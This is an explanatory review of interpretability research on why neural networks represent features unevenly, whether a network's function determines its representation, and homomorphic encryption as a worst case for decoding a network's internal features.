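| One object | Two | Shape, but less strongly |
| Three objects, two of them irrelevant | Two | Colour and texture |
| Three objects, with relations to report | Two | Colour and texture |

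Most of the change seems to come from the irrelevant objects. Adding them doesn't alter what the network has to output about the first object, but it reverses which property an analyst would find most prominent.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that residual connections may favour features that require combining information over a large area. Shape is one such feature, as are nesting depth and sentence structure, which dominated the transformer encoders. Residual connections made little difference in the multilayer perceptrons, whose inputs have no spatial layout. The suggestion is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't by itself explain why two extra objects would reverse the preference.

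These results show that easy or early features don't always end up dominant, though being learned first is an advantage in some networks. In the ResNets, colour briefly dominated before shape overtook it. In the multilayer perceptrons that learned the hard feature first, the easy feature later overtook it.

The results support a weaker claim, that networks often give unequal variance to features with similar roles, and that which feature gets more depends on the architecture, the layer, the labels and what else is in the input. The preference for basic properties over relations was more consistent than the preference for colour over shape. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) write that transformers and convolutional networks have "similar types of biases". Both do have biases, but this description glosses over differences in which features they favour. Because the direction of a bias can reverse,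 the biases are even harder to correct for.

### A classifier trained on photographs

All of these networks were small, and all of the data was synthetic. For evidence from a more realistic model, Lampinen's team cites *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024). Lampinen and Hermann also co-wrote that paper, so it is not fully independent support. It examines a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The model reached 78.9% accuracy.

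Nobody knows in advance which features such a model uses. Fel and colleagues therefore trained a dictionary of 10,000 directions to reconstruct the activity of the 2,048 units in the penultimate layer, and treated each direction as a feature. Replacing the original activity with the reconstruction left more than 99% of the model's predictions unchanged.

To measure a feature's complexity, they tested how well a linear decoder could recover its final value z from each earlier layer. If f_ℓ(x) is the activity of layer ℓ for image x, and there are n layers, then

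$$K(z,x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\big(f_\ell(x) \to z\big)$$

The term inside the sum is *V-information*, the information that a restricted class of decoders can extract. For the linear decoders in this study, it equals the variance of z multiplied by the decoder's R². If z has a variance of 1, complexity is one minus the average R² across layers. In a ten-layer model, a feature would score 0 if it could be decoded perfectly from every layer, and 0.9 if it could be decoded perfectly from the last layer but not at all from the others.

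The measure assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy to decode linearly as possible. If a layer holds the information in another form, the feature looks more complex than it is. Fel and colleagues say that their results clearly violate this assumption early in training.

The scores nonetheless look sensible. The simple features included sky, sea, lines and blurred backgrounds, while the complex ones included ears, whiskers and insect legs. Simple features passed along the residual connections with little change after about the third block, while the network built complex ones gradually over many layers. More complex features also tended to become available later in training, but the correlation was nearly 0.5, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

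They also measured each feature's importance, defined as the average size of its contribution to the score of the predicted class. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), importance had no clear relationship with complexity. After 90 epochs, the important features were mostly simple ones. This was partly because the most important 1% of features had become simpler, meaning that a decoder could recover them from earlier layers. Progressively removing the complex features still caused a noticeable loss of performance, which shows that they mattered as a group.

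Lampinen and colleagues cite this study as finding similar biases in larger models and more natural data. It supports the part about learning order, but it doesn't report how much of the variance simple and complex features explain. The features also don't have matched roles, because they all help to choose a single label and each complex feature contributes less. If the network represents the complex features weakly, that might accurately reflect how little it relies on each of them. The controlled experiments were designed to exclude that explanation.

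### Language models

In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) measured how variance divides up in 14 pretrained language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Abrahao grouped each model's activity by the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next in the text, then sorted the tokens into ten broad categories.

Excluding one model with abnormal geometry, differences between the categories accounted for about 4–12% of the variance, and differences between tokens in the same category for 4–13%. The remaining 79–91% was variation between contexts that led to the same next token. An analyst who kept only the largest sources of variance would therefore mostly see differences between contexts. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size.

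In the Pythia family of models, the broad categories' share peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps of training, fell to 5–7% by mid-training, and then partly recovered in four of the six sizes. The categories emerged early but did not keep their early share, which is another reason to doubt that learning order alone has a lasting effect.

Abrahao suggests that a distinction gets variance in proportion to the information it has to carry, which would make this sort of unevenness look less like a bias. The more a choice between tokens depended on context, the more widely the model spread the average patterns for those tokens, with a correlation of about 0.76 after controlling for frequency and other factors. This explanation would fit the stronger representation of noun identities in the grammar task, but it can't account for the original result in multilayer perceptrons, where the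 easy and hard features each carried exactly one bit.

Evidence from natural data also suggests that frequency matters. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that, for facts such as the capital of France, how well a linear map could connect "France" to "Paris" inside a model correlated strongly with how often the two terms appeared together in the training data. This held throughout pretraining. The finding agrees with the stronger representation of common features in small networks, but it concerns the quality of a linear map rather than a feature's share of variance.

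Language models also seem to learn simple patterns before complex ones. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study training dynamics, reports that the models' predictions first track the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples, across model sizes and architectures. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that transformers have a strong simplicity bias on artificial tasks. This bias helps them learn from noisy data but makes complex features that are hard to extract difficult to learn. The paper does not test whether this also happens with natural data.

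*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason to care about easy features that dominate a model's representations. The researchers trained transformers with about two million parameters on invented facts about people's births and deaths, written in two artificial languages. The answers were cities and years, and were the same in both languages. When the language was easy to recognise and gave some clue to the answer, the models tended to represent the same fact differently in each language.

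All the models recalled more than 99% of the facts in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. That accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with a score for how similarly a model represented the same fact in both languages. So the strength of the language feature revealed a weakness that the ordinary test had missed, which is a point in favour of analysing representations. However, these models were tiny, and the language was useful to them early in training.

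The evidence for larger models is more indirect. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues examined language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026). They counted the neurons whose activity closely matched that of a neuron in a separately trained model. The count grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons would have only three to five times as many matches. The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained mixed.

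Dravid and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which a network gives its most important features their own neurons and mixes the others together. If this is right, large networks still represent features unevenly, and the features that are easiest to read become a smaller fraction of the whole. But the model assumes that importance determines which features get their own neurons, and their matching method ignores how much a neuron's activity varies, so the results provide little evidence about variance that is disproportionate to a feature's role.

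None of these studies compares the variance of two features that play equal roles in a large pretrained model and that the model computes equally well. Models with billions of parameters clearly represent features unevenly, and they show the same preferences in learning order that contribute to this unevenness in small networks. It is unknown whether simplicity or output position still has its own effect at that size. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their tasks required much less use of context than ordinary language does. A fairly direct test would be to train a large model to report two matched features in varying order, and to measure both in the same layer at the same position.

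## Mathematical results on whether function determines representation

The experiments show that training tends to produce uneven representations, but they don't settle whether a network needs those proportions to compute its features. For networks with one hidden layer, the mathematics shows fairly clearly that almost any proportions will do, unless something other than the function, such as a preference for small weights, narrows the choice. The same mathematics helps explain why the features a network learns early often end up large.

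### Why strong patterns come first and grow larger

A two-layer linear network turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x and then into an output ŷ = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so the network can't compute anything that a one-layer linear network couldn't. The hidden layer does change how the network learns, because how fast each layer's weights change depends on the other layer's weights.

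Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved the equations for gradient descent on squared error. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlations between inputs and outputs then contain everything the network can learn from, and a singular value decomposition splits them into separate *modes*:

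$$\Sigma_{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{T}$$

Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs, v, with a pattern across the outputs, u. Its strength s measures how closely the two go together. In the case that Saxe and colleagues solved, the modes don't interfere with one another, and two numbers describe each one: the weight a from the input pattern into the hidden layer and the weight b from there to the output pattern. They change according to

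$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab) \qquad\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Each weight multiplies the other's growth, so a mode with tiny weights hardly moves at first, then speeds up, and stops when ab reaches s. Training keeps a² − b² constant, so two weights that both start near zero stay nearly equal. Writing g for the product ab and setting a = b gives

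$$\tau\frac{dg}{dt} = 2g\,(s-g)$$

The time that g takes to grow from a small value ε to within ε of s is then approximately

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, learning time is inversely proportional to strength. The staggered order comes from depth, because in a network with no hidden layer the time is τ ln(s/ε), without the division by s, so the network learns all its modes at about the same time.

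*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) used these equations to model how children learn categories. Its smallest dataset listed the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network learned to distinguish animals from plants before it learned to distinguish birds from fish, because the broader distinction accounts for more of the data. Between these two stages, it partly predicted that a salmon can fly.

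They also worked out that, by the end of training, the hidden-layer activity for a mode of strength s is √s times the input pattern. If the inputs have unit variance, the mode's hidden variance is s, so strong modes have larger hidden variance as well as being learned earlier.

Suppose a network has two independent yes-or-no inputs, one present in 50% of cases and the other in 10%, both standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. Each input has a corresponding output, which is 1 if the input is present and 0 if it is absent. For an input present in a fraction p of cases, the mode strength is √(p(1 − p)).

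| | Present in 50% | Present in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mode strength | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Learning time, with ε = 0.001 | 12.4τ | 19.0τ |
| Hidden variance at the minimum-weight solution | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Share of hidden variance | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Variance of the target output | 0.25 | 0.09 |

These figures come from the formulas, not from an experiment. They agree in direction with the prevalence experiment with multilayer perceptrons, in which rare features explained less variance. But they don't support the explanation that rare features have less variance because the network learns them later. In the equations, each mode's strength determines both its learning time and its final size. Since the modes don't interact, training on the rare output first would lead to the same final variances.

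Turning on the rare feature shifts the hidden activity more than turning on the common feature does, by about 1.83 compared with 1.41. The rare feature has less variance only because it is usually off. If the inputs are coded as 0s and 1s with their averages subtracted, the minimum-weight solution shifts by exactly 1 for both features. If a trained network shifted less for a rare feature, there would have to be another cause.

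Linear theory also can't explain the most striking comparison in the experiments, between a copied bit and a feature that is 1 when an odd number of four bits are 1. The hard feature isn't correlated with any single one of its bits, so its mode strength is zero and a linear network would never learn it.

The evidence for a link to nonlinear networks therefore comes mostly from simulation. Saxe and colleagues found that a network with tanh units, trained on hierarchical data, followed their learning curves reasonably well, though they expected this to depend on the problem. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review later work and conclude that linear networks consistently learn some components of a task before others. Smaller initial weights, greater depth, noisier training steps and penalties on large weights all strengthen this tendency.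 Lampinen and colleagues likewise found a larger gap between easy and hard features in deeper networks. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for a common cause.

### Changing the representation without changing the function

The learning equations describe where training leads from one kind of starting point. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out, independently of training, every set of weights that makes a two-layer linear network fit its data as well as possible. Their results hold for any training data, provided the hidden layer has at least as many units as the smaller of the input and output layers.

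Take any invertible matrix Q, apply it to the hidden layer and undo it in the readout:

$$W_1 \to Q W_1 \qquad\qquad W_2 \to W_2 Q^{-1}$$

The product W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ equals W₂W₁, so the output is the same for every input, but the hidden activity changes from h to Qh. If each column of H holds the hidden activity for one input, the representational similarity matrix (RSM) changes from HᵀH to HᵀQᵀQH.

In the example above, multiplying the hidden activity for the rare feature by 10 and dividing its readout weight by 10 would raise its variance from 0.3 to 30, and its share of the total from 37.5% to about 98%. Every copy of a simple feature carries the same information, as the earlier comparison with XOR showed, but that doesn't determine how much variance the feature has.

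A network with spare hidden units has even more freedom, because it can carry information about the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the readout discards it or cancels it out. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had to output each item's position in a hierarchy. They found weights that solved this task perfectly while the hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. The RSM was highly structured, but its structure was unrelated to the hierarchy.

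If W₁ stays fixed and W₂ changes, the network computes a different function with the same hidden activity, and therefore the same RSM. So neither the function nor the RSM determines the other.

Braun and colleagues then divided the solutions into four classes by what the weights minimise besides the training error. Here "size" means the sum of squares.

| Class | What the weights also minimise | Is the RSM unique? |
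|---|---|---|
| General linear solution | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares solution | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm solution | Size of the hidden activity plus size of the readout weights | Yes, and it reflects the targets |
| Minimum weight-norm solution | Size of both sets of weights | Yes, and it reflects the targets and the inputs |

They call a representation *task-specific* if the training data fully determine its RSM, and *task-agnostic* if the RSM depends on which weights the network happens to have. Even a task-specific representation is unique only up to rotation and reflection, so the responses of single units can still differ completely between networks.

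Saxe and colleagues had proved a more restricted version in 2018. In their simulations, two networks that started from different small weights ended up with nearly identical RSMs, while two that started from large weights did not, although they computed the same function. They also showed that, in networks with the smallest possible weights, the output similarity matrix is the square of the hidden-layer similarity matrix. The illustration follows this rule, since 0.5 and 0.3 are the square roots of 0.25 and 0.09. A minimum-weight linear network therefore represents features more strongly when they account for more of the output, but the increase is less than proportional.

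To test how this freedom affects common measurements, Braun and colleagues simulated networks that moved at random through solutions of one class without changing their outputs. For task-agnostic networks, the correlations between RSMs fluctuated unpredictably. For task-specific networks they stayed constant, but a minimum-representation network and a minimum-weight network with the same function still didn't match perfectly. A linear decoder that worked on the hidden activity at the start soon failed. Neuroscientists have recorded similar slow changes in animals whose behaviour is stable, and the simulations suggest that this drift need not mean the brain area is computing anything different.

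### Why only some kinds of noise constrain the representation

Trained networks and brains often have representations that reflect the structure of their tasks, which is puzzling if almost any representation would work. Braun and colleagues considered whether such representations might have advantages that accuracy on the training data doesn't measure.

Better generalisation isn't the reason, at least in these networks. The error on new data depends only on the overall map W₂W₁, and any change to the hidden layer that the readout undoes leaves this map alone. The same applies to noise in the inputs. If random noise with variance σ² reaches the network along with the input, it passes through the whole map and adds an expected error of

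$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$$

Robustness to input noise therefore favours the least-squares solutions, which have no unique RSM.

Noise in the weights is different because it enters between the layers. An error in a readout weight does more damage when the hidden activity it multiplies is large, and an error in an input weight does more damage when the readout weights that follow are large. With the noise in the two layers suitably scaled, the expected error over P training examples is

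$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 + c\right)$$

where X contains the inputs and c doesn't depend on the weights. The two sizes in brackets are exactly what a minimum representation-norm solution minimises. The only way to be as robust as possible to this noise is therefore to have a task-specific representation.

Suppose a network with balanced weights multiplies the hidden activity for a mode of strength s by q and divides the readout by q. If noise in both layers counts equally, the error it adds is proportional to s(q² + 1/q²), which is smallest at q = 1. Inflating the rare feature tenfold, as above, doesn't change the network's answers without noise, but it makes the error noise adds through that mode about 50 times as large.

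Braun and colleagues checked these ideas in a nonlinear network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network had 1,024 hidden rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Braun and colleagues changed the hidden activity for 1,024 training images until it resembled a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every image in the training set. This did not guarantee that the network's function stayed the same, because the scores behind the predictions could change. They therefore also applied transformations that preserve the outputs exactly, and these too could remove the task's structure from the RSM.

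In these networks, adding redundant or rescaled units did not affect robustness to input noise but generally reduced robustness to weight noise, as in the linear case. Duplicating units reduced it less than the other changes did, because the duplicates' errors partly averaged out. The paper suggests that networks and brains might share representations because both are under pressure to tolerate noisy parameters. This is plausible for brains, since synapses are noisy, but the calculation shows only that the pressure would have this effect if it were strong enough, not that evolution or learning actually responds to it.

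### Adding, duplicating and scaling features

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (September 2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues extended the argument to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They studied *parameter symmetries*, which are changes to a network's weights that don't change its output for any possible input.

Researchers already knew of many such symmetries, some of which look unrelated. Theiss and colleagues proved that all the symmetries in their catalogue affect the hidden layer through combinations of three operations and their inverses. The RSM is the sum of one similarity table for each hidden unit, so the effect of each operation on it is easy to calculate.

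| Operation | How the output stays the same | Effect on the RSM |
|---|---|---|
| Scale a unit's activity by k | Divide its outgoing weights by k | Multiplies the unit's contribution by k² |
| Replace a unit with n copies | Divide the outgoing weights by n | Multiplies the contribution by n |
| Add new units | Give them zero outgoing weights, or let them cancel one another | Adds new contributions |

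ReLU units can be scaled freely by any positive k, but some other kinds of unit cannot. Tanh units, for instance, allow only a sign flip, though copying still allows a network to give one feature more weight than another.

The function does impose one constraint. Theiss and colleagues distinguish *essential* features, which the function requires, from *auxiliary* ones, which only some versions of the network contain. No combination of these symmetries can remove an essential feature. An analyst who knew the function could therefore work out which essential features must be somewhere in the hidden layer (for ReLUs, up to a choice between two mirror-image units), but not how large any of them would be. This is encouraging for attempts to find everything a network uses, but an analysis limited to the largest signals could miss essential features.

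Their main demonstration uses the XOR of two bits. Gradient descent produced six different networks that solved the task, each with two ReLUs. These fell into two families, and the RSMs of networks from different families were nearly uncorrelated.

This alone doesn't show that one function can have different representations, because Theiss and colleagues define a function by its output for every numerical input, including values between 0 and 1. Two networks can both solve XOR and still be different functions. For example, max(0, X − Y) + max(0, Y − X) and max(0, X + Y) − 2 max(0, X + Y − 1) both compute XOR for all four pairs of bits, but when X and Y are both 0.5, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1.

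Theiss and colleagues therefore held the entire function fixed. They took one of the six networks and added a unit from the opposite family with a readout weight of zero. Then they duplicated the unit and scaled up both copies, which moved the RSM towards that of the opposite family without affecting the output. This produced networks with exactly the same function but nearly uncorrelated RSMs, as well as networks with different functions but highly correlated RSMs. Braun and colleagues had found the same double dissociation in linear networks.

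Such changes can be larger in wider networks. For ReLUs and similar units, the range of possible correlations with a fixed reference, such as an RSM from brain recordings, grows with width until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on what the network computes. If the number of test inputs P is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, then in general a wide enough network can have a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or to −1 with any reference, whatever its function.

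The width needed for the proof's guarantee grows quickly with the number of test inputs, P. The proof guarantees the full range once a network has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more hidden units than the smallest network that computes the same function. That is 44 extra units for 10 test images, 4,949 for 100, and almost half a million for 1,000. Narrower networks may also reach the full range, but a large and varied set of test inputs probably makes a misleading match harder to produce.

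These results also weaken the argument that large models will converge on the same representations because harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks trained on broad, difficult tasks can differ less. Theiss and colleagues object that developers usually make models larger as tasks become harder, and the extra units make more solutions possible again. If different models do develop similar representations, the way they are built or trained must account for at least some of the similarity.

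### Minimum-norm selection and features with equal roles

One possible explanation is that training favours small weights. For a single ReLU, the function fixes the product of the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights, but not their individual sizes. If the product is c, the sum of their squares is smallest when both sizes equal √c. The squared size of the incoming weights is then c, so the unit's contribution to the RSM is proportional to c. Adding a unit that has no effect on the output only increases the sum of squares, so the minimum excludes such units.

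Theiss and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this works for a whole hidden layer. Minimising the weights removes the auxiliary features and scales each essential feature by the size of its contribution to the function. For ReLUs, one ambiguity can remain, because two units that switch on in opposite directions can split the same contribution in different proportions. If the function also fixes those proportions, all minimum-weight versions of the network have the same RSM, however many units they have. The six XOR networks meet these conditions.

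This seems at first to conflict with the experiments, in which features with equal roles had very unequal variance. If training tends to produce small weights, and small weights give each feature variance in proportion to its role, the easy and hard features should have had about equal variance.

The two groups of researchers use "feature" differently, which is part of the answer. For Lampinen and colleagues, a feature is a property that the network outputs, such as the XOR of two bits. In the theorem, a feature is what a single hidden unit computes, and a network may need several hidden units to output one property.

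A hypothetical network shows how much difference this makes. Its inputs are three independent bits, A, X and Y, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and its two outputs are A and the XOR of X and Y. One ReLU copies A, and two others compute max(0, X − Y) and max(0, Y − X). The weights are the smallest that preserve the function.

| | Easy feature (A) | Hard feature (XOR) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the units that compute it | 0.25 | 0.27 |
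| Share explained by the feature's value | 49% | 17% |
| Share explained by all patterns of its inputs | 49% | 51% |

The units for the two outputs have nearly equal variance, but the easy feature explains almost three times as much of the total variance as XOR does. The rest of the activity in the XOR units depends on which of the two bits is on, information that the output doesn't include. If the network computes XOR with the max(0, X + Y) formula, the easy feature explains 30% of the variance and XOR explains 9%. Features with equal roles can therefore explain unequal shares of the variance even under ideal minimum-weight selection.

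Rare features can also have low variance even when the representation faithfully reflects the function in the theorem's sense. The theorem measures a unit's contribution by its weights, not by how often it is active. A copied bit that is on half of the time can therefore have about 250 times the variance of a bit with the same weights that is on once in a thousand inputs. As a result, ranking features by variance can give a very poor idea of what the network can do.

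This doesn't explain everything Lampinen and colleagues found. Counting all patterns of the hard feature's inputs removed the easy feature's lead only in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

The effect of training order is harder to reconcile with the theory. If two networks with one hidden layer compute exactly the same function, and both have the unique minimum-weight representation of it, their representations must be the same regardless of training order. So if the theorem applied to the networks in the experiments, either they computed different functions or training didn't find the minimum-weight representation.

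Lampinen and colleagues matched the networks' accuracy but not their exact outputs. A classifier's answer depends on which side of a threshold its score falls, so a network can be equally accurate on two features while producing much larger scores for one. If the easy feature had larger scores, perhaps because the network had longer to increase them, minimum-weight selection would give it more hidden activity. The feature's larger variance would then reflect a real difference in the function that accuracy would not reveal. Comparing the sizes of the scores would be a simple way to check.

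There is also good reason to doubt that ordinary training finds the minimum. As Simon and colleagues explain, networks can train in a "rich" regime, in which the hidden features adapt to the task, or a "lazy" one, in which the hidden layer barely changes and many tiny weight changes add up to the right output. A lazy network's hidden activity therefore mostly reflects its random starting weights. Scaling down the network's output pushes it towards the rich regime, and scaling it up does the opposite. In Lampinen's experiments, the choice of optimiser could even reverse the bias when combined with dropout, which is hard to explain if every method selects the same representation.

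The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer, but the experimental networks had four. Deeper networks can vary in more ways, since an intermediate layer can lose structure that doesn't affect the output. Even for a single hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues don't claim that their symmetries connect every pair of networks with the same function, or that gradient descent reaches the minimum-weight version.

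## Encrypted computation as a worst case

In all of the networks described so far, a linear readout could recover the answers from the last hidden layer, however strange the rest of the activity looked. A linear readout can fail to recover even the answers when a system uses homomorphic encryption. This kind of encryption lets somebody without the key compute with encrypted data and produce a correct encrypted answer, without learning the data or the answer. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) use it as an extreme case because such a system clearly computes with certain features, even though its designers chose representations that nobody can read without the key.

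Cryptographers suggested computing on encrypted data in 1978, but nobody had a scheme for arbitrary computations until Craig Gentry found one in 2009. Gentry explains in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* that any computation can be built from simple operations on bits. XOR is addition modulo 2, AND is multiplication, and the other operations can be built from these two. A scheme that can add and multiply encrypted bits as many times as necessary can therefore carry out any computation.

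### A toy version with the key 101

The easiest scheme to follow uses only whole numbers, and comes from van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, pick a random whole number q and a small random whole number r, and compute

$$c = pq + 2r + m$$

Decrypting c means dividing it by p, taking the remainder nearest to zero, and checking whether that remainder is odd. The division removes pq and leaves 2r + m. Since 2r is always even, the remainder is odd exactly when m is 1.

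If the key is 101, then 712 (with q = 7 and r = 2) and 508 (with q = 5 and r = 1) are both encryptions of 1.

| Encrypted calculation | Result | Remainder modulo 101 | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 712 | 712 | 5 | 1 |
| 508 | 508 | 3 | 1 |
| 712 + 508 | 1,220 | 8 | 0, which is 1 XOR 1 |
| 712 × 508 | 361,696 | 15 | 1, which is 1 AND 1 |
| 712 × 712 × 712 | 360,944,128 | 24 | 0, which is wrong |

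The quantity 2r + m is called the *noise*. Adding two encrypted numbers adds their noise, and multiplying them multiplies it. Whether the resulting noise is odd or even follows XOR for addition and AND for multiplication. Whoever does the arithmetic doesn't need the key.

The last row is wrong because the noise has grown too large. The noise is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, but dividing by the key, 101, leaves a remainder of 24, which is even instead of odd. Decryption is reliable only while the noise stays below half the key, here 50.5, and multiplication increases the noise quickly.

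In Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, the computer doing the work runs the decryption procedure on the encrypted number using an encrypted copy of the key, so the bit stays encrypted. This replaces the accumulated noise with a smaller, predictable amount. A scheme that can run its own decryption procedure and still tolerate the noise from one more operation can therefore perform any number of operations. The integer scheme can't quite do this, so van Dijk and colleagues publish a hint about the key that allows some of the decryption work to be done in advance.

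The toy version is not secure, because anyone with a few encrypted numbers could try every odd key up to a few hundred and see which one leaves unusually small remainders. The real scheme uses much larger numbers and relies on the difficulty of finding a number from a list of its near-multiples. Nobody has proved that this is hard, but the known attacks take far too long to be practical.

### What an analyst would see

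The toy example can still show how standard analyses would handle such a code. Suppose a unit's activity is the encrypted number c, q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and r anything from 0 to 2, and m is 0 or 1 equally often. Almost all of the variance in c comes from q, and m explains about 0.0003% of it. Checking whether c itself is odd or even doesn't reveal m, because that depends on q as well.

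The size of an intervention is also a poor guide to its effect. Adding 1 to 712 flips the decrypted bit, while adding 101 leaves it unchanged.

In a properly secure scheme, each value has many possible encryptions, and it is hard to tell even whether two encryptions contain the same value. Representational similarity analysis would then fail, because the representations of inputs that share a feature would look no more alike than those of inputs that don't.

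In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts, using a different scheme that handles approximate arithmetic. Everything that depended on the prompt stayed encrypted through all 32 layers. In one test, all three encrypted runs gave the expected next token. The server had every weight and every number it computed, but still could not read the prompt.

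That is fairly close to the position of an interpretability researcher, with the important difference that the server can run the same model on its own unencrypted prompts and study it in the usual way. The encryption hides the content of a particular run but not the algorithm. Gentry notes that a user could also encrypt a description of the function, which would hide both.

### What follows from the example

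A system can compute systematically with features that no simple decoder finds. If an analyst fails to decode a feature, she can conclude only that it is not in a form her decoder can read. The feature may still be present. With the key, decoding the toy example takes two lines of arithmetic, so whether a feature is decodable depends on the method used.

Lampinen and colleagues also draw a conclusion about compositionality, the ability to build complex representations out of simpler parts by general rules. Researchers usually test for it by checking whether the parts are still visible in the whole, for instance whether the pattern for "red square" contains the patterns for "red" and "square". An encrypted computation can follow a compositional rule perfectly and still fail this test, because only the right, highly nonlinear decoder can extract the parts.

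But this is also true of a system that has memorised an arbitrary code for every input, which people would normally call non-compositional. Lampinen and colleagues therefore question whether representational analysis can rigorously establish that a system's computations are compositional or not. Behaviour seems to be better evidence, because a system that applies a general rule should handle new combinations of familiar parts, while one that has memorised its answers should not.

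The example does not show that training produces codes like these. People put considerable effort into designing homomorphic encryption to defeat an adversary. Ordinary training does not reward secrecy, and the example does not include a trained network that invented its own encryption. It shows that inferring a network's computation from its representations can fail, but not that it usually fails.

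### Cost

Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses. They suggest that this kind of practical constraint may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

Encrypted computation takes a lot of memory and time. Gentry's example settings use λ bits of noise, a key of λ² bits and a q of λ⁵ bits, where λ is the security level. With λ = 100, a single encrypted bit would take up more than a gigabyte. Newer schemes are much more efficient, but Fan and colleagues still needed 366 seconds on one high-end graphics processor to process 128 tokens. *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (2025) reports times of seconds to minutes for single layers of the size used in transformers. *EncFormer* (2026), which combines homomorphic encryption with another cryptographic method, is roughly 30,000 times slower than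 ordinary inference.

These figures are falling. Fan and colleagues took 1,652 seconds with an earlier method on the same hardware, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* describes a chip that Intel claims is over a thousand times faster than a server processor at the arithmetic involved. But these speedups don't make a network any more likely to learn encryption during training, because encryption would use some of its limited units and precision without improving accuracy.

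The amount of computation required is therefore a good reason not to expect secure encryption in a trained network. It is a weaker reason to rule out codes that are merely hard to read, since most of that computation goes into resisting deliberate attack. Some rearrangements add no computation at run time. Fan and colleagues, for example, used a known technique that rotates the model's hidden activity to spread out extreme values, and they folded the rotation into the weights in advance. A rotation scrambles the individual units, but every feature that was linearly decodable remains so. Between rotation and full encryption, there must be codes that need fairly little computation but that a linear decoder cannot read. The earlier example, in which one unit holds the sum of four bits, is one such code.

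### Later layers have to read earlier ones

Another reply is that a network has to be able to use its own representations, so information that the next layer's weighted sums can't extract would seem to be useless to it.

This is right for the last hidden layer. A feature that sets an output through a linear readout must be linearly decodable from that layer, however little variance it explains. An analyst who knows what the outputs are can find those features from the readout weights.

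Earlier layers can keep features encrypted. In the toy example, every addition and multiplication operates directly on the encrypted bits, so a later step can use a feature without decrypting it. For the reply to hold, the network only has to decrypt its results before the output.

The server running Llama never has the key, but an encrypting network would need to have it somewhere in its weights. A researcher with access to all the weights could in principle find it, which puts her in a much better position than a codebreaker, though she would still have to recognise the key among billions of unlabelled numbers.

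### Why do networks often resemble each other?

The remaining, empirical reply is that researchers often find similar representations in separately trained systems, which is surprising if representations can take almost any form. For example, two networks that encrypted the same features with different keys could run the same algorithm and yet have completely unrelated activity.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes weak universality from strong universality. Under weak universality, models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently. Under strong universality, the representations themselves converge. Models that ran the same algorithm encrypted with different keys would fit the weak version but not the strong one.

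The best-known strong claim is the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh's team tested this by measuring whether different models place similar data points close together.

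*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists three proposed causes. Training favours simple solutions, larger models can represent more functions and so are more likely to have one in common, and fewer representations can serve many tasks at once. (The last of these is the argument that Theiss and colleagues dispute.)

Lampinen and colleagues offer two readings of convergence. The pessimistic one is that systems mainly agree on the easiest features, which dominate all their representations whether or not those features matter most to the computation. The optimistic one is that learning systems arrive at similar representations because they face real constraints, such as what they can compute efficiently, what the task demands and what their learning process tends to find.

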